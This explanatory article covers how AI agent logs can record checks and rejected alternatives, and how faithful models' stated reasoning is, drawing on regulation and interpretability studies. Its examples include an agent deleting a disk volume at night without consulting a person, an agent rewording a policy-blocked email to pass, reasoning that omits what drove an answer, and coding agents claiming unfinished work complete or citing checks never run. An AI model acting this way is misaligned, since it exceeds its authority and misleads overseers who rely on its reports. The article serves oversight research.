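# Recording the checks an AI agent ran and the alternatives it rejected

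## What agent logs record and what they leave out

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until a task ends. A language model by itself produces only text. To let it act, developers surround it with ordinary software, called the harness, and give it a list of tools, such as a command that reads a file, a database query, or a function that sends an email or erases a disk.

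In each round of the loop, the harness sends the model the task, the list of tools and a transcript of everything so far. The model replies with text, which may include a tool call. A tool call gives the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, in a fixed format that a program can read. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the transcript. The model then reads the longer transcript and produces either another call or a closing message. A task can take from a few rounds to hundreds, depending on its length.

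Every tool call and result passes through the harness, so the harness can record them without the model's cooperation. The resulting action log is a time-ordered record of the agent's tool calls, their results and related events. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes such logs as semi-structured. The logging software fixes the form of some parts, such as the model's identifier and the nesting of one operation inside another. The user's question, the documents the agent retrieved and the model's messages are free text. Demand for these logs is growing along with the use of agents. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 Deloitte report in which 74% of surveyed companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% had a mature way of governing them.

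The harness cannot record the computation inside the model that led from the transcript to the tool call. A reviewer who wants to know why an agent did something therefore has to rely on other material, which varies a good deal in quality.

### Actions, rationales, checks and rejected alternatives

An action log can contain four kinds of content that differ in who writes them and how they could be proved wrong.

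Actions are the tool calls, with their arguments and results. The harness writes these entries, so they are wrong only if the harness has a fault or someone alters the log afterwards.

A rationale is the reasons an agent states for an action, before or after taking it. The model writes it like all its other text. A rationale is faithful if it reflects what produced the action, but models sometimes give reasons that played no part in what they did. A work report is the agent's account, given during or after a task, of what it did and achieved. Work reports have much the same problem as rationales. A work report is faithful if it claims no more than the records support.

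A check is an operation that tests a stated condition and returns a result, such as running a test suite or looking up whether an account has permission to delete a file. A check entry is the log entry for one check. It records what the check tested, which version it tested, the method, and the result. A program produces the result, and a reviewer can rerun the check and compare results as long as the thing tested still exists. Some harnesses require a pre-action check, which must run before an action takes effect and can block it.

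The last kind is the rejected alternative, an action that was available and considered at a decision but not taken. A reviewer can use the list of tools and the agent's permissions to establish that an action was available. Establishing that the agent considered it is much harder, because the only evidence is usually text from the model.

### One deletion, logged three ways

In this invented example, a company's server keeps its data in a 2,000 GB storage pool that is 97% full. At two in the morning, an agent is told to bring usage below 90%, which means freeing a little over 140 GB. It can delete old log files, ask a person, or delete vol-17, a 300 GB disk volume in the pool that is detached, meaning that no machine is currently using it. The agent deletes vol-17.

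The barest log of this event is a single tool call:

```
14 Apr 02:14:07  delete_volume(volume="vol-17")   result: ok
```

With a rationale, the entry becomes:

```
14 Apr 02:14:07  delete_volume(volume="vol-17")   result: ok
                 rationale: "vol-17 is no longer in use and has
                 a backup. Deleting it frees enough space."
```

With checks and rejected alternatives as well, it becomes:

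```
14 Apr 02:13:31  check:     is vol-17 attached to any machine?
                 result:    no (detached 2 Mar)
14 Apr 02:13:38  check:     does a snapshot of vol-17 exist?
                 result:    yes (taken 23 Feb)
14 Apr 02:13:44  check:     do logs older than 90 days exceed 140 GB?
                 result:    no (45 GB)
14 Apr 02:14:02  rejected:  delete old logs
                 reason:    frees too little (check at 02:13:44)
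                 rejected:  ask the on-call administrator
                 reason:    "no reply likely before morning"
14 Apr 02:14:07  delete_volume(volume="vol-17")   result: ok
                 rationale: as above
```

A snapshot is a copy of a volume's contents at one moment, and in this example it is stored on a different system. The table shows what a reviewer could learn the next day from each version.

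| Reviewer's question | Bare tool call | With a rationale | With checks and rejected alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent delete, and when? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What reason did it give? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the volume in use? | No | Agent's word only | Yes: detached since 2 March |
| Did a full copy of the data exist? | No | Agent's word only | Yes: the copy predates the detachment |
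| Would deleting old logs have been enough? | No | No | Yes: 45 GB, too little |
| Could a person have answered in time? | No | No | Agent's word only |
| Did these facts lead the model to its choice? | No | No | No |

The fourth row matters most here. The rationale correctly mentions a backup, but the snapshot dates from 23 February and the volume stayed attached until 2 March. Anything a machine wrote to the volume in that last week is gone. A reader can find this gap by comparing the two dates in the longer log, but not from the rationale alone or from the bare call, whose result is "ok". If the lost week mattered, the deletion was a silent failure, an action that takes effect wrongly without raising an error.

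Suppose now that the company forbids deleting a volume without a snapshot newer than the volume's last detachment. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple formal account of when a log can settle whether such a rule was followed. Checking a rule against a log has three possible outcomes: comply, violate and undecidable. If even one field that the rule needs is absent from every logged step that could help to decide it, the outcome is undecidable, however many other events the log contains. The snapshot rule needs two dates. The bare call and the rationale supply neither, so on those logs the outcome is undecidable. On the longest log it is "violate". Nian and colleagues concede that the result is not deep, but it means that somebody has to choose a log's fields before the incident.

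The entry about the on-call administrator has weaker support than the entries around it. The agent rejected the old logs because of a measurement, which that entry cites. It rejected asking the administrator without checking the duty roster or sending a message, and the entry gives only an unsupported statement as the reason. Both entries have the same layout, so a hurried reader could easily give them the same weight.

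Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates the same problem with an invented example about email. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log gives the number of a permission issued by the firm's authorization server, and the server's own log confirms that a named user approved it beforehand. For another, the agent's log has only a confirmation that the agent recorded from its own chat window, and the server's log has no matching permission. Both emails look approved to someone who reads only the agent's log. Zhao concludes that anyone checking a claim about an agent must first establish which records would show whether it is true and who writes them.

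### The proposal and its limit

The proposal is that whenever an agent acts, its log should also record the checks it ran, their results, and the options it rejected. The log would still include the agent's rationale, but reviewers could test the added material and rely less on the agent's word.

A record of checks shows what the agent established before an action, but not why the model chose that action. Two runs of the server example can leave identical logs even if the checks affected the decision in only one of them. In the first run, the model reads the result of the attachment check and would have stopped if the volume had been in use. In the second, the model was already going to delete vol-17 in the first round, ran the checks because its instructions called for them, and would have deleted the volume whatever they returned. Telling the runs apart would take an experiment, such as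 replaying the run with the check reporting that the volume is attached and seeing whether the model still deletes it.

For many purposes, a reviewer needs to know whether the deletion was justified on the facts available at 02:14. The check entries largely settle that, even if how the model reached the decision stays unknown. Human records have a similar limit. In Zhao's email case, the auditor can confirm from three separately written logs that an approval came before the email, but not what the approver understood or intended. The limit matters more when the question is about future behaviour. A company deciding whether to let the agent work unsupervised on a hundred servers would want to know whether a bad check result stops it.

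### What existing systems capture

Most systems record the actions well. Wang and colleagues compare 16 approaches to agent logging and sort the content into five categories:

- execution context, such as which agent acted and in what state
- the inputs and results of each operation
- runtime measurements, such as time taken and cost
- reasoning, where the agent states a plan or rationale openly
- permission information, such as what the agent had authority to do

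Systems commonly record the context, the inputs and results, and the measurements. Fewer record reasoning and permissions. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because software can observe an input or a result directly as the agent runs, while somebody has to deliberately expose a reason or a permission and tie it to the action it belongs to.

Checks and rejected alternatives have no category of their own, though some systems may still record them. A check that the agent runs through a tool will usually appear under inputs and results, like any other tool call. On a busy server, the lookup that found vol-17 detached may be one of hundreds, with nothing to show that the deletion was based on it. Rejected alternatives are less likely to be recorded, because an action that nobody took has no input or result. It appears in the log only if the model mentions it in a stated plan. The format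 in the survey closest to the proposal is Agent Execution Records, which divides each step into intent, observation, inference, evidence and revisions of the plan. The evidence could include a check, but the format as the survey describes it has no separate place for the options an agent rejected.

The location of the logging software also affects what it can record. Most of the 16 approaches build it into the harness or the agent's own program, with access to the model's messages and plans. A smaller group logs from outside, where the agent's requests reach other systems. One tool, AgentSight, monitors the agent's network traffic and its requests to the operating system without changing the agent's code. Logging from outside can record effects that the inner log misses, but it provides less information about which task and step an event belongs to. Few systems combine the two. In the server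 example, the storage system might run its own test for attached machines before it agrees to delete anything. A log inside the harness would then contain "ok" but no record of the test.

Logs can also leave out the history of an action. Nian and colleagues report that current logs seldom represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers between agents as separate phases. They describe an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that the agent changed the wording and got a person's approval on the second attempt. Without that history, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the policy. The blocked email is in effect a failed check, and it is probably what the auditor would most want to see.

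Software can try to fill such gaps later. Wang and colleagues discuss a system called Watson, which reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its visible inputs and outputs. The result is another model's inference, not the agent's own output. It may help an engineer find a bug, but it is much weaker evidence about a disputed deletion than a log entry made at the time.

### What the EU AI Act requires

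The EU AI Act requires logging and human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The high-risk categories are the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification, and AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, which Annex I covers. An agent that tidies the storage of an ordinary company server would normally fall outside both categories, so the Act would not require anyone to log its deletions.

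The duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus did not change the wording of the logging and oversight articles.

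Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, monitoring it after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation in use. The article does not mention the system's reasons or the options it rejected.

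The article comes close to requiring a record of checks in one case, remote biometric identification, where a system compares, say, a face with a database. The log must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database against which the system checked the input, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Because the article requires the input data only where a search led to a match, a log could meet these requirements without recording anything about the inputs to searches that found no match.

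Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces), interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. A log with check entries could help with several of these tasks, but the article doesn't require a particular method, and a provider could try to meet it with a good interface and training. Article 26 adds duties for deployers, the organisations that use a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to competent people and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

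How much detail these articles require is debatable. Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, goes further and argues that the usual log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough to comply when people and AI do high-risk work together, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. That is a reasonable reading of the log's purpose, since nobody can monitor what a log omits, but the wording does not require it. The Commission may narrow the question in the guidelines that the Act calls for on Articles 8 to 15.

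### A control that asks about alternatives

Guidance from the financial industry is more explicit. FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, publishes a voluntary catalogue of AI risks and controls for banks and similar firms. In control MI-21, *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, it tells firms to document why an agent selected specific tools and "why alternatives were rejected". A later passage extends this to decisions in general, with the qualification "when possible".

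MI-21 sets out four tiers of logging rather than expecting this of every agent. A firm chooses a tier for each use after a written analysis of the risks. At Tier 0, for low-stakes work under human supervision, the firm keeps little beyond basic security events, because a stored log can itself leak data. Tier 1 keeps prompts, data flows, tool calls and outcomes, which are enough to reproduce what happened but not to explain why. At Tier 2, the agent must state its reasoning before each tool call, and the log should include an analysis of alternatives where feasible. Tier 3, for high-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems, adds fuller context and protection against tampering. At Tier 1, the server agent's log would contain roughly the bare tool call with its surrounding prompts and data. At Tier 2, it would also contain the rationale and perhaps a line or two about the old logs.

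FINOS also compares the tiers with the AI Act. It says Tier 3 directly satisfies the basic logging duty in Article 12, while Tiers 0 and 1 fall short for systems under Annex III. The conclusion about Tier 1 is hard to derive from Article 12, which requires logs of relevant events but not of reasoning. A firm may still have good reasons to go beyond Tier 1 that are clearer than the text of Article 12.

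MI-21 gives less attention to checks than to rejected alternatives. It asks firms to record guardrail violations, which are in effect failed checks, along with risk assessments and the quality of input data. It does not generally ask for the checks an agent passed before acting, so even a Tier 3 log could omit the date of the snapshot in the server example. It also warns that some model providers hide part of the model's reasoning, so firms that use those models cannot fully meet Tier 3. For rejected alternatives, MI-21 does not require evidence to support the reason for the rejection, so "no reply likely before morning" would be enough. The value of such an entry then depends on how far anyone can believe the reasons a model gives.

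## How far an agent's stated reasons can be trusted

US courts judge a federal agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought preferred shares in it while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans for its reorganisation. The Commission approved a plan that let other preferred shareholders convert their shares into new stock but excluded the shares the managers had bought, because it read earlier court decisions as forbidding such purchases. The Court found that those decisions did not forbid them. The Commission also argued in court that its long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule, but the Court would not uphold the order for that reason because the Commission had not relied on it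 when it made the order.

In a later case, *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court considered whether an agency could defend a decision with reasons it added afterwards. In September 2017 the department ended DACA, a programme that shielded about 700,000 immigrants from deportation, giving as its only reason that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in that explanation, a new Secretary added other reasons, including that Congress should make such policy. The Supreme Court refused to consider them, even though the Secretary herself had given them, because "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". An agency may explain its original reasons more fully, or make a new decision on new grounds, but it may not attach new reasons to an old decision. Reasons that appear after a challenge may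 just be a convenient position for the lawsuit, and opponents who answer one reason soon face another.

The rule does not apply to every decision that courts review. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out that courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeals court may affirm a correct judgment that a lower court reached for the wrong reason. The rule settles which reasons an agency has to defend, but it does not establish that the agency's original reasons were sincere.

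*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) applies the same thinking to records of decisions in general. A record written after the decision may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

An agent's log can contain both reasoning written before a tool call and explanations requested afterwards. The earlier reasoning is in the transcript when the model produces the call, so it can affect the call, whereas a later explanation cannot. If an administrator asks the server agent the next morning why it deleted vol-17, the model reads the old transcript, including the deletion and perhaps a complaint about it, and writes new text. This is a good reason to prefer the earlier text, but that text can also be a rationalisation if the model had in effect settled on the deletion before it wrote any reasoning.

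### Testing whether reasoning is faithful

Nobody can read a model's real reasons directly, so researchers set up situations in which a faithful account would have to change or mention a particular factor, then check whether the model's account does.

The best-known way to test a model's stated reasons is to plant a hint and check whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option was always in the same place. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that place on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, they justified the chosen answer and never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompts of reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*,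 a review by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), covers both experiments and notes Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate how unfaithful the reasoning is. All four models are well behind those now in use, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

Another method needs no planted hint. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", and some models answered yes to both. If a model gives an argument for each answer, at least one argument must be wrong, and a general lean towards "yes" would explain both answers better than either argument does. The method works only for questions that can be reversed like this, and few of an agent's decisions can be.

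A more direct approach is to look for the answer inside the model before it starts to reason. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of yes-or-no questions. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, at the last point before the reasoning began. They averaged the activations over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

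w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

For each new question, they measured how closely the activations pointed in the direction w and used that score to predict the final answer. They evaluated the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

| Task | AUC before any reasoning (range over five models) | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning |
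|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Is this sports statement plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Does this conclusion follow logically? | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 points |

Where reasoning hardly improved accuracy, the models' answers could be predicted almost perfectly in advance. Predictions were much less accurate on the logic questions, where most of the models needed the reasoning. This suggests that a reader can learn more from the reasoning before a hard decision than from the reasoning before an easy one.

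Cox and colleagues then tried to push the models towards the wrong answer by adding multiples of w to their activations during reasoning. This changed answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. Sometimes the model gave a false premise that supported the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times it gave true premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them.

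The reasoning given for an answer can still be true when the answer is readable in advance. A doctor who recognises a rash at a glance can still give the right reasons for the diagnosis. And in the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested, the pushes seldom changed the answer.

### Editing the prompt: the CHIVE study

If a stated reason is correct, it should predict what the model will do when the circumstances change. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, an automated system built on this idea. CHIVE runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, most from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour and tries to explain it by running 5 to 15 experiments. In each experiment it edits the prompt, collects new responses and counts how often the behaviour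 still occurs. A separate model then judges how well the experiments support the explanation. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2.

In one case, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. Gemma traced these steps correctly and then usually gave the range as 2 to 9. CHIVE tried a series of edits:

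| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Rename them to `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Rename them to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what the two values do | 73% |
| Remove the surrounding script | 93% |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% |

The model treated `max` and `min` as the ends of the range because of their names, even though its own arithmetic had just shown otherwise. A reader of that response would have seen correct reasoning followed by a wrong conclusion, with no sign of the cause.

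The last row is harder to interpret. CHIVE's report on this case rejects the idea that Gemma avoided mentioning a bug to seem helpful, because the error persisted after a direct request to find bugs. But the request halved the error rate, a fall of 44 percentage points. Elsewhere, the study counts an edit as changing a behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by at most 15, so this result is in between. Karvonen and colleagues accordingly treat only the measured outcomes as ground truth, not the explanations CHIVE writes about them.

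They then used the outcomes to test tools that read a model's activations. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, received a transcript and a proposed edit, and had to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools:

- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words
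- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into labelled features

None of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone, for either model studied. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night optimising how the predictor used the tools. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. The autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

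All three tools had done well in earlier tests, where they had to find a quirk that researchers had trained a model to hide. Such a quirk shows up as something foreign to the conversation. Some feature of the prompt causes ordinary behaviour, and it is hard to tell which. The predictors could only read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment itself, so the result does not rule out other methods. For now, though, a company that wants to know why its agent deleted a volume would probably learn more by editing the prompt and rerunning the task than by applying one of these tools to the log.

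CHIVE also found misleading written reasoning in cases where no hint had been planted. Qwen3-8B, a small model with reasoning on, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and wrote that the show had been a big hit. When CHIVE moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, although the show was just as famous as before.

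A model's reasoning can also omit the decisive point. A user asked the same model for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, and in 29 of 30 responses it portrayed the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead. In 27 of the 30, the model planned the timeline in its reasoning without discussing how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, it portrayed the leader as peace-seeking in only 3 of 30. The reasoning didn't misstate the choice, but it would have given a monitor no warning that the model was about to ignore the instruction.

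### Explanations requested afterwards

Karvonen and colleagues also asked models to explain their behaviour afterwards. They gave each explanation, together with the transcript, to five other models of varying strength and asked those models to predict the effect of edits. The explanations did not improve predictions beyond what the transcript alone allowed. Training on CHIVE's findings produced explanations that helped the weaker models but misled the stronger ones, because they confidently named specific causes that were often wrong. This suggests that training agents to write in a more precise and confident style may not produce better rationales.

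Models did no better at reporting planted cues that had changed their answers. When untrained Qwen models were asked to explain moral judgements that the user's stated opinion had changed, they almost never mentioned the opinion. On exam questions where a suggested answer had changed the model's answer, Qwen3-8B mentioned the suggestion 9% of the time and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B 38% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, given the transcripts of the moral judgements, erred in the other direction, attributing every answer to the user's opinion, including those the model would have given without it.

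To test whether a model knows something about itself that an outsider does not, the researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits would change behaviour. They trained each model both on data about itself and on data about the other. If a model had some access to its own workings, it should predict its own behaviour better than the other model could from the same data, but neither model did. Earlier studies disagree on whether models have such access, and larger models may differ. On this evidence, though, an explanation requested afterwards is another interpretation of the transcript and deserves no extra weight for coming from the agent that acted.

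A model's explanation of its reasoning can be wrong without any motive to mislead. Barez and colleagues recount work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a remembered pattern for sums of roughly that size with a separate calculation. But when asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

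Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues in which models' own explanations did help to predict their behaviour. Those models were classifying rows of a table, where a decision depends on a few named quantities, whereas the CHIVE cases were unusual behaviours and mistakes in open-ended conversations. An agent that approves refunds from five fields of a form may therefore give more useful explanations than one that manages a server.

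### From reasoning to conclusion to action

All these experiments test whether the stated reasons produced the answer. A log can also fail more simply, when the reasoning does not support the conclusion or when the agent concludes one thing and does another. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated these two failures by having language models play Texas Hold'em poker in a simulator.

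The agents nearly always did what they said they would do. When they had to write their decision on a labelled line, the action contradicted it in 0.7% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, although DeepSeek supplied the line in only 62% of its responses. Wang also tried a program that inferred the decision from phrases in the reasoning, such as "should raise". It reported contradictions in 26.4% of Haiku's decisions and 22.0% of Gemini's, but most of these were errors by the program, which often picked the wrong option because players mention several in passing as they reason. A harness that records rationales should therefore store the conclusion in a separate field, which software can compare with the tool call.

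The step from reasoning to conclusion was less reliable. In a separate run, each agent wrote down its estimated chance of winning the hand, the pot odds, a rule and its decision. The pot odds are the cost of staying in divided by what the pot would then hold. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call (match the current bet). In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule it had just restated required a raise, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

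Haiku made 653 errors in which all four lines were readable. It broke its own stated rule in about a third of them and misjudged its chance of winning in slightly more, and the rest were close decisions. When Haiku broke the rule, it acted more cautiously than the rule required 99.5% of the time. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut these violations from 13.9% of all decisions to 6.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner seldom broke the rule, and doing so accounted for only 8.4% of its errors.

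Wang argues that these findings do not depend on what the best play was, because they compare the agent with its own stated rule. That is true of each case but not of the proportions, because a decision counted as an error only if it differed from the simulator's reference action. The rule is also a crude guide to poker. Pot odds help a player decide whether to stay in, and a player with a 42% chance against several opponents might do well just to call. Haiku's judgement may have been better than the rule. Even so, a reader of the log would be wrong to think that the rule determined the action, and "marginal strength" may have been the more accurate part of the rationale.

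### Evidence that written reasoning matters

An agent's written reasoning can affect its actions. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in a text simulation of household tasks. At each of 400 decisions, the agent had to choose between an expert's action and an inferior alternative. The researchers inserted a plausible but wrong rationale for the alternative into the agent's reasoning. The original model then chose the alternative 81.75% of the time and the expert's action 2.25% of the time.

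Liu and colleagues also trained a version of the model by rewarding it for picking the expert's action, without grading its reasoning. That version followed the false rationale only 28.25% of the time. When they stopped it from writing a rationale, its accuracy fell from 86.50% to 80.75%, so the reasoning helped, but the model still chose correctly most of the time without it.

The experiment shows that text placed where a model reasons can control what the model does. It is weaker evidence about ordinary runs, in which the model writes the text itself and may only be putting into words a choice it would have made anyway. Cox and colleagues found both effects in the same models. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of their 20 combinations of model and task. Yet on the anachronism questions, where the answer could be read almost perfectly in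 advance, substituting reasoning that contained a mistake changed more than half of every model's answers.

When training makes an agent more resistant to bad arguments, the agent is safer, particularly if an attacker can plant text in the documents it reads. But its actions also depend less on its written reasoning, so the reasoning is weaker evidence of why it acted. A company that replaces the model behind an agent cannot assume that the rationales in the new logs are as reliable as those in the old ones.

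Reasoning can also influence an answer while leaving out an important cause. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured models' confidence in their final answers after each reasoning step. If the reasoning merely justifies a choice already made, confidence should be high from the start and stay there. The pattern depended on the models' training. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for models trained to follow instructions and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

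Lewis-Lim and colleagues then added cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. Some of the imitation-trained models gradually became more confident in the suggested answer as they reasoned, without ever acknowledging the cue. Their reasoning was an incomplete explanation, but they were still using it to reach the answer. The models trained by reinforcement learning could be highly confident in the suggested answer before they began reasoning. Their confidence then hardly changed, even when they credited the professor, suggesting that the reasoning had little effect on the answer. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and the researchers leave longer agent tasks to future work.

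Visible reasoning may also help an outside reader predict a model's behaviour. In the CHIVE study, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits with an AUC of 0.81 when Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, and 0.87 when the transcripts included its reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the reasoning is a plausible cause of the improvement. However, switching the reasoning on also changed Qwen3-8B's behaviour, and therefore the questions the predictor had to answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the reasoning. A better test would show the predictor the same transcripts with the reasoning visible and then hidden. If the gain is real, it is modest, and in cases like the Wilson story the reasoning contained no clue.

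### What a rationale is evidence for

Task success gives a reviewer fairly weak evidence that an agent's stated reasoning is faithful. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled more than 1,000 pieces of model reasoning. They judged the reasoning unfaithful for 185 of 790 correct answers and faithful for 189 of 393 wrong ones. The experts could look only for signs in the text, such as skipped steps or selective explanations, so they may have missed unfaithful reasoning that read smoothly.

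How the reasoning fails also affects what a reviewer may infer from it. Barez and colleagues consider reasoning actively misleading when it argues for an answer while hiding what really influenced that answer. When a model takes a shortcut without stating it, they call the reasoning "lossy, not false", and consider it useful if someone validates it. A reviewer can seldom tell from a single log entry which kind of failure it shows. Barez and colleagues recommend that developers keep using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but test its faithfulness before offering it as an explanation.

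In the server example, the agent's rationale was that vol-17 was no longer in use and had a backup. If the agent wrote this before the deletion, the log shows that those words were in the model's context when it acted. A reviewer can check both claims against the storage system, whatever the model's real reasons were. The rationale also fixes the agent's stated grounds, much as an agency's original reasons do in court. If the agent later defends the deletion by citing a cost target it had not mentioned, the reviewer can treat that as a new argument. The poker results suggest that a statement such as "I will delete vol-17" is a good predictor of the next tool call, so it is useful to software that can block the call.

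The rationale cannot establish that the model chose the deletion because of the backup. Establishing that would require replaying the decision with the snapshot lookup returning "no", perhaps 30 times as in the CHIVE study, because a single run may not be typical.

A rationale that does not mention an influence is poor evidence that the influence was absent, and weaker evidence than a stated reason. The models in the hint experiments regularly left out the factor that had changed their answer. Something alarming in the text, such as a plan to get around a permission, deserves investigation, but finding nothing alarming does not show that the agent did nothing wrong.

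The same caution applies when a rationale refers to other events. Agents sometimes report checks they never ran, so "I confirmed that a backup exists" does not show that the agent ran the lookup. An agent may also write "I considered asking the administrator" when it was never likely to ask, and a reviewer could estimate that likelihood only by running the same decision many times.

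## Recording a check and its result

Most of the evidence on how agents misreport checks comes from software development. A coding agent edits a project's files, runs tests and ends with a work report, which is often the main thing the developer reads before accepting the work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared such reports with logs of the sessions they described. Many of the false claims they found appeared alongside checks the agent had actually run.

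### False claims in work reports

The sessions came from a public dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) present in *SWE-chat*. Developers join by installing a tool that logs their sessions with coding agents and links each session to the code it produced. By September 2026 the dataset held 2 million tool calls from more than 700 public code repositories.

To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues built on *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of moments in 20,574 coding sessions when a developer objected to something the agent did. Such problems became less common over time, but inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them. Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 annotations of inaccurate self-reports and kept the cases where a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted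 that it was wrong or unsupported. That left 395 claims. The records did not establish the state of the work for 56 of them, and the researchers sorted the other 339 into four categories and eleven subtypes.

| Category | Share of claims | Subtypes (number of claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong quantity (11), wrong account of an action (13), wrong check outcome (21) |
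| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong source (3), wrong object (13), wrong version or state (12) |
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | Unfinished work called complete (110), promised conditions not handled (71), intermediate result taken as proof that something works (56) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported cause (25), incorrect technical rule (17) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. They cover only false claims that a user noticed and an agent admitted, so subtler kinds may be under-represented.

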